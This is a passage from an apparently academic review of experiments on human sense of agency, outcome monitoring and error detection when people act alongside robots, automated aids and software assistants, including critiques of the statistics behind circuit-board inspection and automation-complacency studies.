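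This would limit the earlier finding with iCub without contradicting it. If people combine several cues to agency, as Limerick and colleagues suggest, then humanlike movement could make up for doubts about the robot's intentions, and a friendly introduction could make up for mechanical movement. Alternatively, the false story may have had little effect, because a participant may hear that a robot is pre-programmed and still respond to it as a person when it hesitates like one.

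A person controlled the robot in both sessions, so the study offers only indirect evidence that human movement was the decisive cue. A direct test would have needed a robot with machine-like timing for comparison. The study also had no baseline, so similar estimates for self and partner cannot establish that either action produced binding.

### A robotic hand in place of one's own

The rubber hand illusion is the best-known demonstration of the second kind of embodiment. People come to feel that a fake hand belongs to them when they see someone touch it while feeling the same touch on their own hidden hand, or when the fake hand copies their movements. Researchers call this feeling body ownership, which is separate from psychological ownership of a piece of work. It is also separate from agency, since people feel that their hand is theirs even when someone else lifts it.

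Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2015), in *The relationship between human agency and embodiment*, used a robotic hand to test whether agency over an external event depends on acting through one's own body. The participant wore a sensor glove, and a blanket hid their arm. The robotic hand lay where their own hand would normally be and copied their finger movements with an average lag of only 14 ms. A tone followed each key press by 300, 500 or 700 ms, and the participant estimated the delay.

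In the main condition, the robot moved the same finger as the participant. In the second condition, the participant pressed with the index finger and saw the robot move its little finger. In the third condition, the experimenter pushed the participant's index finger onto the key, and the robot's index finger moved at the same time. The first of the three experiments also had a condition without the robot, in which participants watched their own hand. Each experiment's analysis included 23 people.

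| Condition | Mean estimate, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own press, robot moves same finger | 370 ms | 279 ms | 297 ms |
| Own press, robot moves little finger | 443 ms | 372 ms | 349 ms |
| Experimenter pushes finger, robot moves same finger | 492 ms | 369 ms | 388 ms |
| Own press, no robot | 384 ms | not tested | not tested |

Participants' estimates were no longer with the robotic hand than with their own, provided that it moved the correct finger. When it moved the wrong finger, their estimates were 50 to 90 ms longer in all three experiments. Comparing correct and wrong finger movements avoids many of the usual problems with binding, because participants made the same voluntary movement in both conditions, knew equally well when it would come and heard the same tone. The conditions differed only in which finger participants saw move.

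Caspar and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency has two components. One depends on the regular connection between what people intend and what happens, whatever the means. The other depends on seeing the expected part of the body make the movement. That would explain why the wrong finger weakened the sense of agency but did not abolish it in the first and third experiments. In the second experiment, however, estimates with the wrong finger were no shorter than when the experimenter did the pushing.

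A simpler explanation is also possible. The robot's index finger lay over a key so that it appeared to press what the participant pressed. When the little finger moved instead, the movement looked less likely to have produced the tone, which may have lengthened participants' estimates, as Buehner's account would predict.

In the second and third experiments, participants also rated how much agency and ownership they felt over the robotic hand, from −3 to +3. The agency questions included whether they felt they were controlling its movements, and the ownership questions included whether it felt like their own hand.

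| Condition | Agency, experiment 2 | Agency, experiment 3 | Ownership, experiment 2 | Ownership, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own press, same finger | 1.44 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Own press, little finger | 0.82 | 1.08 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Experimenter pushes, same finger | 0.04 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Either agency or ownership could partly persist when the other was weak or absent. When the robot moved the wrong finger, people still felt some control over the hand but no longer felt that it was theirs. When the experimenter did the pushing, they felt little control, yet the hand still seemed somewhat theirs. The third experiment supported this with a behavioural test, in which participants pointed with their left hand to where they felt their hidden right hand was. Over each block, the perceived position drifted towards the robotic hand when the same finger moved, even if the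 experimenter did the pushing, but not when the wrong finger moved.

These ratings are about the movement of the hand, while the time estimates are about the tone. A surgeon using a remote-controlled instrument might feel it is an extension of her arm and still feel detached from what happens to the patient, or the reverse. Making a device feel like part of the body therefore doesn't guarantee that its user feels responsible for its effects.

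The device's appearance may matter less than its movement. Roselli and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which participants saw either a hand or a sphere, which moved either with their own hidden hand or differently from it. Matching movement strengthened binding, whether people saw a hand or a sphere. By contrast, Roselli and colleagues think a human-like shape is important in robot partners. Both can be true, because a person controlling a sphere can compare what they see with their own motor signals, while a person watching a robot has no such signals to compare.

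### When the device pushes back

A motorised prosthesis or exoskeleton may move the user as well as follow the user's movements. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, 22 people moved a motorised handle to steer a cursor to one of three targets. The handle gave a short push towards the correct target in one block of trials, towards a wrong target in another, and no push in a third. The cursor lagged 300, 500 or 700 ms behind the hand, and participants estimated the lag. After each block, they rated their agency using questions adapted from the robotic-hand study.

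| Push from the handle | Agency rating (0 to 1) | Error in estimated lag | Person's share of the moving force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | −56 ms | 100% |
| Towards the correct target | 0.68 | −78 ms | 77% |
| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 | −47 ms | 80% |

The paper emphasises that ratings were higher with correct help than with a wrong push, but this difference fell just short of significance (p < 0.07). Ratings were highest when the machine did nothing. The lag estimates suggest that binding was strongest with correct help, but the push had no significant overall effect on these estimates either. Only the drop in ratings from no push to a wrong push was clear. The results fit the idea that help in the right direction takes away little of people's sense of agency, but they don't show that it adds to it.

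The study concerns embodiment only in the looser sense that the machine was physically coupled to the person, since it did not measure whether the handle or cursor felt like part of the participant's body. For someone wearing an exoskeleton, that coupling may matter more than whether the exoskeleton feels like their own leg. The wearer can immediately feel a push in the wrong direction, whereas a pilot has to read a display to find out that the autopilot has selected a wrong heading.

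### The robot's acts and one's own

A robot that resembles a person, or that people see as an agent, seems to strengthen binding for the robot's actions. Some evidence suggests that it also strengthens binding for the actions of the person working with it. Sahaï's participants showed more binding for their own actions with the humanoid than with the servomotor. In a study by Barlas (2019) that Roselli and colleagues review, people pressed keys on a humanoid robot's instructions, and those who found the robot more human-like, likeable and intelligent showed stronger binding for those presses.

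However, Ciardo et al. (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, found that people rated their agency over their own successful action lower when a robot could also have acted. A human partner had the same effect, but a passive air pump did not. This suggests that seeing a robot as an intentional agent, which makes people feel connected to its actions, also reduces their sense of agency over their own.

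Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since binding and ratings have gone in opposite directions before, as with the shared handle. The studies also made different comparisons. Ciardo et al. compared working with a robot to working alone, whereas Sahaï's group compared one machine partner with another. A humanoid could weaken agency relative to working alone and still weaken it less than a servomotor does. The division of labour probably matters too. When each partner responds to a separate signal, it is clear who should act, but when either could do the job, the person who does it shares the credit with a partner that might have done it instead.

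It is unclear which of these effects would be better for oversight. People who experience a robot's action as partly their own might care more about how it turns out, or they might trust it as readily as their own hand. If they instead feel less like the author of their own action, they might pay less attention to its result, or they might have correctly noticed that another agent was available.

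### Robots that failed to act

None of these studies measured how well people checked a robot's work. Participants mostly judged the timing of a tone that always followed the press. The robot had nothing to get wrong, and participants had no finished product to check for faults, as someone inspecting circuit boards after a robot would.

Roselli and colleagues came closest to a supervision task, because iCub failed to press its key in one trial out of ten. Participants had to notice this and press the key themselves before the clock hand completed ten turns, or lose 10 of their 120 points. These trials were meant to ensure that participants watched the robot, and the analysis did not relate binding to how well they stepped in. Such an analysis would probably have shown little, because ten turns took more than 25 seconds and few people would miss an omission with that much time to notice it.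 With a shorter deadline, the task would test whether vicarious agency makes people better or worse at catching a robot's failures.

In the reaching study, the machine was wrong throughout one block, and people still reached the correct target almost every time. Across all conditions, only 2.7 per cent of reaches failed. But participants knew where they were going and could feel the handle pushing elsewhere, so they did not have to look for the error, as they would with a plausible mistake.

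An exploratory analysis in the 2026 study with the human-controlled robot suggests that people may attend differently to a robot even when their time estimates are the same. Beta activity, a brain rhythm related to movement, suggested that participants disengaged from the joint action earlier with the robot than with a person. If so, two people could show the same binding but differ in how long they stay involved after finishing their own part, which is when they would have to notice a partner's mistake.

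## Attention to outcomes when a second agent could have acted

A person who disengages early from a shared task may also respond less to its outcome. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, recorded brain responses to outcomes in a game where either of two players could act but only one needed to. When the other player could have acted instead, participants felt less agency over the results of their own actions, and their brains responded less to those results. The other player was supposedly human, but later experiments used the same kind of game with a robot and with software.

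### Stopping the ball before it crashes

The game imitates an emergency with several bystanders. In diffusion of responsibility, people feel less responsible, and often do less, because others could act too. One common explanation is that nobody can tell who caused what. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* attributes several real cases, including some in medicine, to this kind of ambiguity. Another is self-serving bias, in which people blame others after a bad outcome. Beyer and colleagues wanted to know whether a second agent also changes the experience of acting.

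According to Le and colleagues, who later adapted the game, participants came to the laboratory in pairs, and each believed that the other was playing in the next room. In fact, a program made the partner's moves. A ball rolled down a slope, and participants had to halt it with a button press before it reached the end and crashed. In one condition they played alone, and in the other their supposed partner could also stop the ball. Participants lost points for stopping the ball but lost more if it crashed, much as helping an injured stranger takes time but ignoring them could lead to their death. It was always obvious who had caused each outcome, which rules out the explanation based on ambiguity.

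The brain response that shrank was the feedback-related negativity (FRN), which researchers treat as a sign of outcome monitoring. Unrelated brain activity hides the response to any single result, so they average the signal over many trials, aligned to when the result appears. The FRN is a dip in this average about 200 to 300 ms after the result. It is usually deeper after a bad result than a good one, which suggests that the brain has begun to evaluate the result by then. A shallower dip therefore suggests weaker evaluation.

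Other experiments fit this interpretation. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) reports that the FRN also shrinks when people gamble with others and when they have less control over results. These findings link the FRN to agency and control, but they do not separately show that people paid less attention. Beyer and colleagues gave participants the same control over the results of their actions in both conditions, to guard against differences in how predictable the results were.

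### Harder choices or convenient excuses

Beyer and colleagues think the partner's influence begins before the result appears. A participant playing alone only has to decide when to press, but one with a partner also has to consider whether the partner will press first and how long the partner is willing to wait. These thoughts compete with the participant's own decision and make it harder, or less fluent. The participant may then take the difficulty as a sign that the action and its result are not fully under their control. On this account, the link between action and outcome is already weaker when the result arrives, so the result gets less attention.

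Earlier experiments give the idea some support. People feel less agency when misleading cues disrupt their choice of action, or when they have to hold more in memory while acting. If this explanation is right, the partner's presence should reduce the sense of agency by about the same amount whether the result is mildly or very bad. If people are instead making excuses, the drop should be larger after heavy losses.

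Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, tested this while scanning participants' brains. A balloon replaced the ball and inflated towards a pin at an unpredictable speed. Participants who stopped it lost 1 to 30 points, usually fewer the longer they waited. If it burst, they lost 80 to 99. On half the trials another player could also stop the balloon, and if that player did, the participant lost nothing. After each trial, participants rated their control over the number of points lost, from 1 (no control) to 8 (complete control).

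The main analysis covered 20 people and included only trials on which they stopped the balloon themselves. Their ratings were about half a point lower when the other player could have acted (0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). Ratings also fell as losses grew, but the other player's presence made no more difference after large losses than after small ones. This is weak evidence against simple blame-shifting, because a sample of 20 gives little chance of detecting a modest difference and because every result was a loss, which left participants no success to take credit for.

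The lower ratings might also be accurate, which would explain them without assuming a difficult choice or an excuse. A participant who stops the balloon and loses 15 points clearly caused the loss, but it was not entirely up to them, because the other player could have spared them by acting. Participants were asked about control, so a rating half a point lower seems reasonable.

### Looking for the difficulty in the brain

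The scans showed more activity on shared trials in several regions, including the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction. Both tend to be active when people think about what someone else is thinking. This fits the first step of the proposed mechanism, that participants were considering what the other player might do.

The evidence linking precuneus activity to the control ratings is weaker. Activity was higher on trials with lower ratings, but this link was no longer significant after correction for testing four regions (p = 0.068). The link also appeared whether or not another player was present. Beyer and colleagues found no sign that precuneus activity accounted for the other player's effect on the ratings (p = 0.4).

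The left angular gyrus seems a better place to look for difficulty in choosing. In earlier work by Chambon and colleagues, it was more active when people had trouble selecting an action and felt less agency as a result. In the balloon game, its activity was similarly linked to low control ratings, though again not significantly after correction. If a partner lowers agency by making the choice harder, the angular gyrus should be more active when the other player could act, but it was not significantly so. After seeing the results, Beyer and colleagues revised their model. They now suggest that the angular gyrus responds to kinds of difficulty that a partner does not affect, while strategic thoughts about the partner compete for attention through the precuneus. This is possible, but revising the model after the fact makes the mechanism harder to refute.

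Reaction times cannot show how difficult a choice was, because participants in this game wait on purpose. Those who waited longer lost fewer points and therefore felt more in control. If slowness were a sign of a difficult choice, one would expect them to have felt less in control.

Personality did not help to explain the effect either. Beyer and colleagues added 19 people who had played outside the scanner, bringing the sample to 39, and found that participants who more readily adopt other people's point of view were not more affected by the partner. If thinking about the partner's intentions lowers agency, it apparently does so regardless of how inclined a person generally is to think about them, although 39 people are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

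The scans also only partly support the claim about outcome monitoring. Visual areas were more active when participants saw the results of trials they had played alone, which Beyer and colleagues interpret as greater visual attention to those results. They did not find the difference in prefrontal areas that they had predicted.

### Gambling alone, in pairs and in groups

El Zein and colleagues studied the same question with a task in which people shared the decision itself. Participants chose between two gambles while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. The analysis included 40 people. In some trials they chose alone. In others they and a partner both chose but only one choice counted, or they voted in a group of five. In the remaining trials another player chose for them, and they only pressed the button they were told to press.

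On two thirds of the trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome. Ratings fell at every step from choosing alone to having someone else choose. The brain's response between 200 and 300 ms after the outcome weakened in the same order. Wins and losses were equally common in every condition, so differences in luck cannot explain the pattern.

In the MEG experiment, participants actually had less influence when others took part. In a pair, the participant's choice counted only half the time, and in a group the others could outvote them. Beyer and colleagues, by contrast, kept control over results the same and changed only whether someone else could act. The MEG experiment therefore supports the idea that people process outcomes less when they have less say in them, but it can't show that the mere possibility of someone else acting is enough to reduce that processing.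 The statistical trend also includes the trials on which participants had no choice, and these probably contributed a good deal to it.

El Zein and colleagues looked for an effect before the outcome too. When a person prepares to move one hand, certain brain rhythms weaken on the opposite side of the head. About half a second after the gambles appeared, this weakening was smaller when people shared the decision than when they chose alone. That would fit a mechanism that starts when people choose an action. But the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in the predicted direction, and not in the stricter two-tailed test (p = 0.09). It also disappeared when the researchers aligned the recordings to the button press instead of the appearance of the gambles.

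The reaction times in this task are easier to interpret than those in the balloon game, since participants had no reason to wait. They took 606 ms on average to choose alone, 601 ms in a pair and 615 ms in a group. Neither shared condition differed significantly from choosing alone. This counts against the idea that the presence of others makes choosing harder, at least when nobody has to guess what the others will do before acting.

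Some of the change in how responsible people felt came after they learned the outcome. Whenever they had a choice, people claimed more responsibility for wins than for losses, and this bias was no larger with others than alone. However, El Zein and colleagues also compared ratings made before and after the result. When the partner or group had ended up with the participant's own choice, a win raised the participant's rating more than when they had chosen alone. Participants did not disclaim more responsibility for losses with others than alone.

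### A robot, a faulty pump and a program

In these experiments the other players were human, or participants believed they were. A driver whose car has automatic emergency braking is in a similar position with a machine, because either the driver or the system can stop the car. A driver who brakes before the system does knows that they stopped it themselves.

Ciardo et al. tested whether a machine can have the same effect, using the balloon game and the small robot Cozmo. Participants stopped the balloon by tapping a cube, and Cozmo had a cube of its own. When participants played alone, Cozmo moved away from its cube and went to sleep. When they played together, it woke up and could stop the balloon, but did so only once 90 per cent of the inflation had passed without a tap. Nobody told participants that a person was controlling it. A second experiment replaced the robot with an air pump.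 In one condition the pump was new and always worked. In the other it was old and sometimes broke down, which stopped the balloon without any loss to the participant. The old pump and the robot offered nearly the same benefit, since the robot stopped the balloon on 31 per cent of shared trials and the pump on 35 per cent.

In Le and colleagues' online game with the growing circle, the artificial partner "Bobby" was only a smiling face on the screen, not a physical machine. In their second experiment, Bobby sometimes watched without being able to act. The table gives the average control ratings for trials on which participants acted themselves.

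| Second agent | Rating scale | Alone | With second agent | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozmo, able to act | 1–8 | 6.50 | 6.23 | Yes |
| Old pump, able to fail | 1–8 | 5.82 | 5.72 | No |
| Bobby, able to act (first experiment) | 1–100 | 68.7 | 63.5 | Yes |
| Bobby, able to act (second experiment) | 1–100 | 71.6 | 62.0 | Yes |
| Bobby, only watching | 1–100 | 71.6 | 69.7 | No |

For the pump, "alone" means playing with the new one. Ciardo et al. conclude that the robot lowered agency because people saw it as an intentional agent and considered what it might do. The pump is a clever control because it helps test whether the lower ratings are simply accurate. A loss depended on the pump not failing, just as it depended on Cozmo not tapping, so if people were only reporting how much was up to them, the pump should have lowered the ratings too.

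But the difference between robot and pump is less certain than it looks. Each experiment had 30 participants, and the drop being significant in one but not the other does not make the difference between them significant. The published estimates are drops of 0.29 and 0.09, with enough uncertainty that a direct comparison would not have reached significance. Participants also stopped the balloon earlier with the old pump than with the new one, which they did not do with Cozmo. Ciardo et al. suggest that participants trusted a broken pump less.

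A third experiment compared Cozmo with a human partner whose face was hidden and who received cues through headphones to play exactly as the robot did. Both partners lowered participants' sense of agency by a similar amount. This shows that a robot can have an effect like a person's, but the analysis included only 26 people, too few to show that the two effects are equal.

The results with Bobby show more firmly that a second agent's ability to act, and not just its presence, lowers how much control people report. The same people rated their control nearly 8 points out of 100 lower when Bobby could act than when it only watched. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it also fits the simpler view that people rated their control accurately, since a partner who can only watch takes none of it away. Testing an automatic stop with no partner, like the old pump, would have helped to tell these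 explanations apart.

The time estimates are harder to reconcile with the mechanism Beyer and colleagues propose, in which a second agent weakens the link in the brain between actions and their outcomes. Le and colleagues interpret binding as a sign of how strongly people represent that causal link, and binding was slightly stronger when Bobby could act. Participants reproduced 91 per cent of the true interval in that condition and 98 per cent when alone. The evidence is modest, with a Bayes factor of 2.3 in the first experiment. In the second, binding did not differ significantly between an active Bobby and one that only watched, so Bobby's ability to act may not have been the cause. Still, the estimates give no evidence of a weaker link. Perhaps people bind an action to its effect just as strongly but care less about whether the effect is good or bad, which is closer to what the FRN is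 thought to measure. A study that recorded both binding and the FRN in the same game could test this.

### Cooperation and rivalry

These games may also exaggerate how much a second agent reduces the sense of agency. In the balloon game, each player does best if the other one acts and bears the loss. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, call the resulting reduced sense of agency "interfered" agency and distinguish it from joint action, in which people work towards a shared goal. They argue that agency is stronger when people cooperate and weaker when they don't. They think the 2016 study by Beyer and colleagues generalises too far in treating the presence of others as tending to lower agency.

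An automatic braking system doesn't compete with the driver to avoid the losses that come with braking. If Silver and colleagues are right, people who see a machine as working with them might lose less of their sense of agency than people who played against Cozmo for the better score. But many experiments with cooperative machines, such as the robot arm that shared its user's joystick, have also found a lower sense of agency, so a common goal evidently doesn't always prevent the loss.

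### One's own results and the machine's

The drop in agency did not make the overall results worse. In the 2018 experiment, participants lost fewer points when the other player could act (an average of 26 per trial, compared with 40 when alone), mainly because fewer balloons burst. In the first Cozmo experiment, the share of balloons that burst fell from 21 per cent to 14 per cent with the robot. A second agent that catches some failures can be worth having even if people feel less in control and attend less to their own results.

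In the first experiment, people stopped the circle themselves on 68 per cent of trials with Bobby as a partner, compared with 82 per cent alone. Some may have left the work to Bobby (social loafing), but Bobby also stopped the circle first on some trials. The figures do not show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

In the balloon and circle games, the ratings that dropped came only from trials on which participants had acted themselves. Trials on which the partner acted are more like oversight, because the person sees the result of a machine's action. Findings about one kind of trial may not carry over to the other. Roselli et al. (2026) found that agency over one's own actions seemed to rely partly on an early brain response called the N1, which they link to predictions from the motor system. Vicarious agency relied on a later response, the P2, which they link to more cognitive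 processes. The two kinds of agency still produced similar binding. A person could therefore pay less attention to the results of their own actions when a machine is available and still watch the machine's results closely, or the reverse.

The main drawback of a smaller FRN may be poorer learning. El Zein and colleagues suggest that people who share responsibility may learn less from the results of their decisions. For example, a supervisor who gives little thought to what happens after each stop might keep stopping a machine too early. That would be a failure of oversight, but a different one from overlooking a fault.

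The games contained no faults, so they could not show whether people overlook faults. Participants only had to read the number of points lost from the screen, whereas a plausible mistake in a machine's work comes with no such number.

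## Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

When a robot misses a defect in a circuit board, the next inspector gets no sign of it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people inspect boards after a robot that occasionally missed defects, and counted how many of the missed defects people caught. The experiment therefore measured error detection directly, which the balloon and circle games could not do.

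### Boards with and without the robot's marks

Participants searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, surface scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurry except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse. The computer could therefore record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

All participants first watched Panda, an industrial robot arm, move a webcam from board to board in a staged inspection. One group then inspected images with red marks on the defects the robot had supposedly found. They had to mark any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The other group inspected the same images without marks and believed that the robot was checking a different set. The robot was working near both groups, so its presence alone cannot explain a difference between them.

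The 320 images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the fourth, so it found about 95 per cent overall. The analysis covered 42 students, 20 of whom worked after the robot and 22 alone.

### Equal effort, fewer defects found

Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference in effort between the two groups, though they had expected people who worked after the robot to search less. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image and sped up from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to 11 seconds in the last. The groups also gave similar ratings of how hard they had tried, how well they had done and how responsible they felt for the task.

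But of the five defects that the robot missed, people working after it found 3.30 on average, while people working alone found 4.23.

The statistical comparisons of area and time cover only the first three blocks, before the robot made any mistakes. Average time per image is also weak evidence of where people looked. Someone working after the robot could have spent longer on the marked spots and skimmed the rest, while someone working alone spent part of the time clicking on defects. Comparing how long each group spent on the unmarked areas would be more informative.

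The person and robot together still did better than a person alone. In the last block, the robot's 19 marks and the 3.30 further finds add up to 93 per cent of the defects, if participants left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80 per cent. The cost of weaker checking shows up in the defects that neither the robot nor the person caught:

defects missed by both = defects missed by the robot × (1 − person's detection rate)

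At the 66 per cent detection rate of the people who worked after the robot, 1.70 defects get through. At the rate of the people working alone (about 85 per cent), 0.77 would get through. A difference of about one defect per person more than doubles the number of faulty parts that are missed.

### How reliable the difference is

The scores were unevenly distributed, so Cymek and colleagues compared the groups with a rank-based test. They report Z = −1.83 and p = .029, but that Z value gives p = .034 in a one-sided test and .067 in a two-sided test. Their reported effect size implies a Z of about −1.89, which would match their p-value in a one-sided test but give .059 in a two-sided one. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted that people would find fewer defects after the robot. However, they do not state that they used one, and the result misses the usual .05 threshold in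 a two-sided test.

Participants also signed up for either a "Human–robot-collaboration study" or a "Visual-inspection study", so the groups may have differed from the start. People who chose the robot study might trust robots more, and those who chose the inspection study might be better at inspection.

Cymek and colleagues also do not report false alarms, so readers cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the people working alone saw the defects better or were more willing to click on anything suspicious.

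### Defects that almost never appear

The robot also made it rarer for people to find defects themselves. By the start of the fourth block, people working alone had found nearly 60 defects, while people working after the robot had encountered no unmarked defects in 240 images. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes the low-prevalence effect, known from baggage and breast-cancer screening, in which people often miss things that they rarely find. This effect could explain the result without loafing, trust or agency. To test this, a third group could work alone on boards that have no defects in the first three blocks and five in the fourth. If they missed as many as the people who followed the robot, rarity would be enough to explain the result.

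The 2024 study offers a partial test. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. In the second experiment, with 57 people in the analysis, some participants inspected images after a supposed human colleague whose marks they could see. The marks were correct for three blocks and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked in the fourth. These participants had therefore also seen 240 images without an unmarked target. They found 3.05 of the nine on average, only slightly fewer than the 3.21 that people working alone found.

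This is some evidence against rarity explaining the circuit-board result. However, targets were rare for everyone in the 2024 study, including people working alone, who found only about a third of them. The marks also disappeared completely in the last block, which may have alerted the second inspectors that something had changed. Panda's failures were harder to notice because it still marked most of the defects while missing five.

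The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, an average of 0.42 over the whole session compared with 1.58. Cymek suggests that the second inspectors had become more cautious about marking anything. If the same happened with the circuit boards, some participants may have seen a possible defect and decided that the robot would have marked a real one.

### Looking but not seeing

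Cymek and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that people working after the robot moved the mouse over the boards as before but paid less attention to what they uncovered. This idea comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, who call it a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to identify each fault and order a repair. Most had a software aid that suggested a diagnosis. They could check the suggestion by opening readings such as tank levels and valve flows, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to do so. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the next one wrong.

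Of the 42 people who had the aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues then looked at how long people spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

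These people may also have noticed the contradiction and quickly decided to trust the aid. To test this, the second experiment, with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then had to say which readings they had opened and how those readings were related. Participants who had opened everything but could not report the contradiction counted as having checked without awareness, while those who could report it but followed the aid anyway counted as having discounted it. Manzey and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error occur, along with failures to check. The method may exaggerate how often people check without awareness, since they can read a value and forget it a moment later.

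The evidence that the circuit-board inspectors looked at defects without noticing them is less direct, because nobody asked them what they had seen. It rests on their finding fewer defects despite apparently equal effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest recording brain activity to measure mental engagement, but the timing of mouse movements might be enough to show whether inspectors noticed a defect they didn't report. Those who moved over it as quickly as over a sound part of the board probably did not notice it, while those who paused before moving on probably saw something and dismissed it.

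### When people leave the checking to a partner

The title of the circuit-board paper refers to social loafing, which means putting in less effort when a task is shared. Research on human groups suggests that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when they expect their partner to do well, and when their work duplicates their partner's. People therefore seem likely to loaf when they inspect boards that a reliable robot has already checked.

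Cymek describes an earlier study with Manzey (2022) in which loafing did appear. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first inspector checked much less than people working alone and found fewer faulty products. They did not put the effort they saved into the other tasks. When they could not see the verdicts, they checked as much as people working alone.

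The 2024 study removed the extra tasks. In its first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and neither inspector showed any sign of loafing. Two inspectors combined found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for one person. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the marks.

| Position | Time per image | Targets found in last block (of 9) | False alarms in whole session |
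|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.62 s | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 8.89 s | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 7.02 s | 3.05 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors were significantly faster than first inspectors but not significantly faster than people working alone, so they were not loafing in the usual sense. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew a colleague would see their marks, although they did not take significantly longer than people working alone (p = .072). Cymek suspects that people loaf more when other tasks compete for their attention, but the 2022 and 2024 studies also differed in other ways.

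A partner's visible mistakes also seem to affect how carefully people check. Cymek cites a study by Conte and Jacobs (1997) in which people checked documents after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

Assigning a second person to watch a machine can fail for the same reason. In a 2018 experiment, also by Cymek, people worked alone or in pairs to monitor the automated decisions of a simulated chemical plant. People in pairs checked so much less that together they did not cover a significantly larger share of the decisions than one person working alone.

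The evidence for loafing with robots is weaker. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alongside a human or robot partner, working either separately or towards a shared result. Speed and accuracy were about the same in every condition, but people reported the least effort when they shared the result with the robot. In the circuit-board study, by contrast, reported effort was similar but performance was worse with the robot.

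The gift-bag task gave people less reason to loaf than the inspection task did. Each bag added to the total however well the partner worked, whereas a second inspection adds nothing if the first was perfect. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner. Onnasch and Panayotidis could have found little loafing because the robot did not make participants' work seem unnecessary.

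### A checker without a body

Cymek and colleagues used a robot because they thought people would treat a machine with a body as more of a social partner. But people can also miss the errors of a machine without a body. In the life-support simulation, many people accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that was only software.

It is harder to say whether people loaf with software. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021), 102 people read car reviews and decided which cars a company should buy. A text-based chatbot offered its own assessments, which were not always correct. People who reported more loafing also tended to attribute more responsibility to the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.71.

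The questionnaire makes this correlation less informative than it looks. One loafing item was "I adopted the evaluations of the VA" (virtual assistant), and anyone who agreed with it would naturally say that the assistant was partly responsible. Another item was whether the assistant had made the task quicker, which could be true of any useful tool. The study also had no group that worked without the assistant, so it cannot show that the assistant reduced anyone's effort.

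Stieglitz and colleagues propose the term "smart loafing" for reducing effort to save mental resources for other work. This makes sense if people reduce their effort where the assistant is reliable and keep checking where it is not. The study did not measure whether people did this, because it did not analyse how many of the chatbot's wrong assessments they accepted.

### Complacency, loafing or weaker agency

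Automation complacency, or checking too little because a system is usually right, seems the best of the three explanations for the circuit-board result, if it includes checking without paying attention. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, link complacency to highly reliable automation that works properly for a long time before its first failure. Panda's 240 images without a mistake fit this description, as does the run of 18 correct diagnoses in the life-support simulation, where nobody had presented the aid as a teammate. Manzey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who had seen an aid fail during training relied less blindly on its diagnoses.

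Social loafing fits less well because participants spent as long searching, and covered as large an area, as they did when working alone. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants reduced their mental effort instead. That may be true, but the only evidence for it is the lower detection rate it is supposed to explain.

People working after the robot may have felt less agency, but Cymek and colleagues did not measure it. Their closest measure was agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the task", which did not differ significantly between the groups. A single item answered after the session is weak evidence either way, and someone can feel responsible for doing a job properly while feeling that nothing they do changes the result. In the first three blocks, the robot missed no defects and people had no reason to remove its marks, so their searching changed nothing. This could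 have lowered their sense of agency, but the same blocks also made missed defects rare and the robot seem trustworthy, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

The life-support experiment offers an indirect comparison, because its aids took over different amounts of the work. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the whole repair once the person had confirmed it. People accepted the wrong diagnosis least often with the third aid (36 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second). If weaker agency caused missed errors, the third aid should have led to the most, because in the flight simulator people's sense of agency fell as the autopilot took over more steps.

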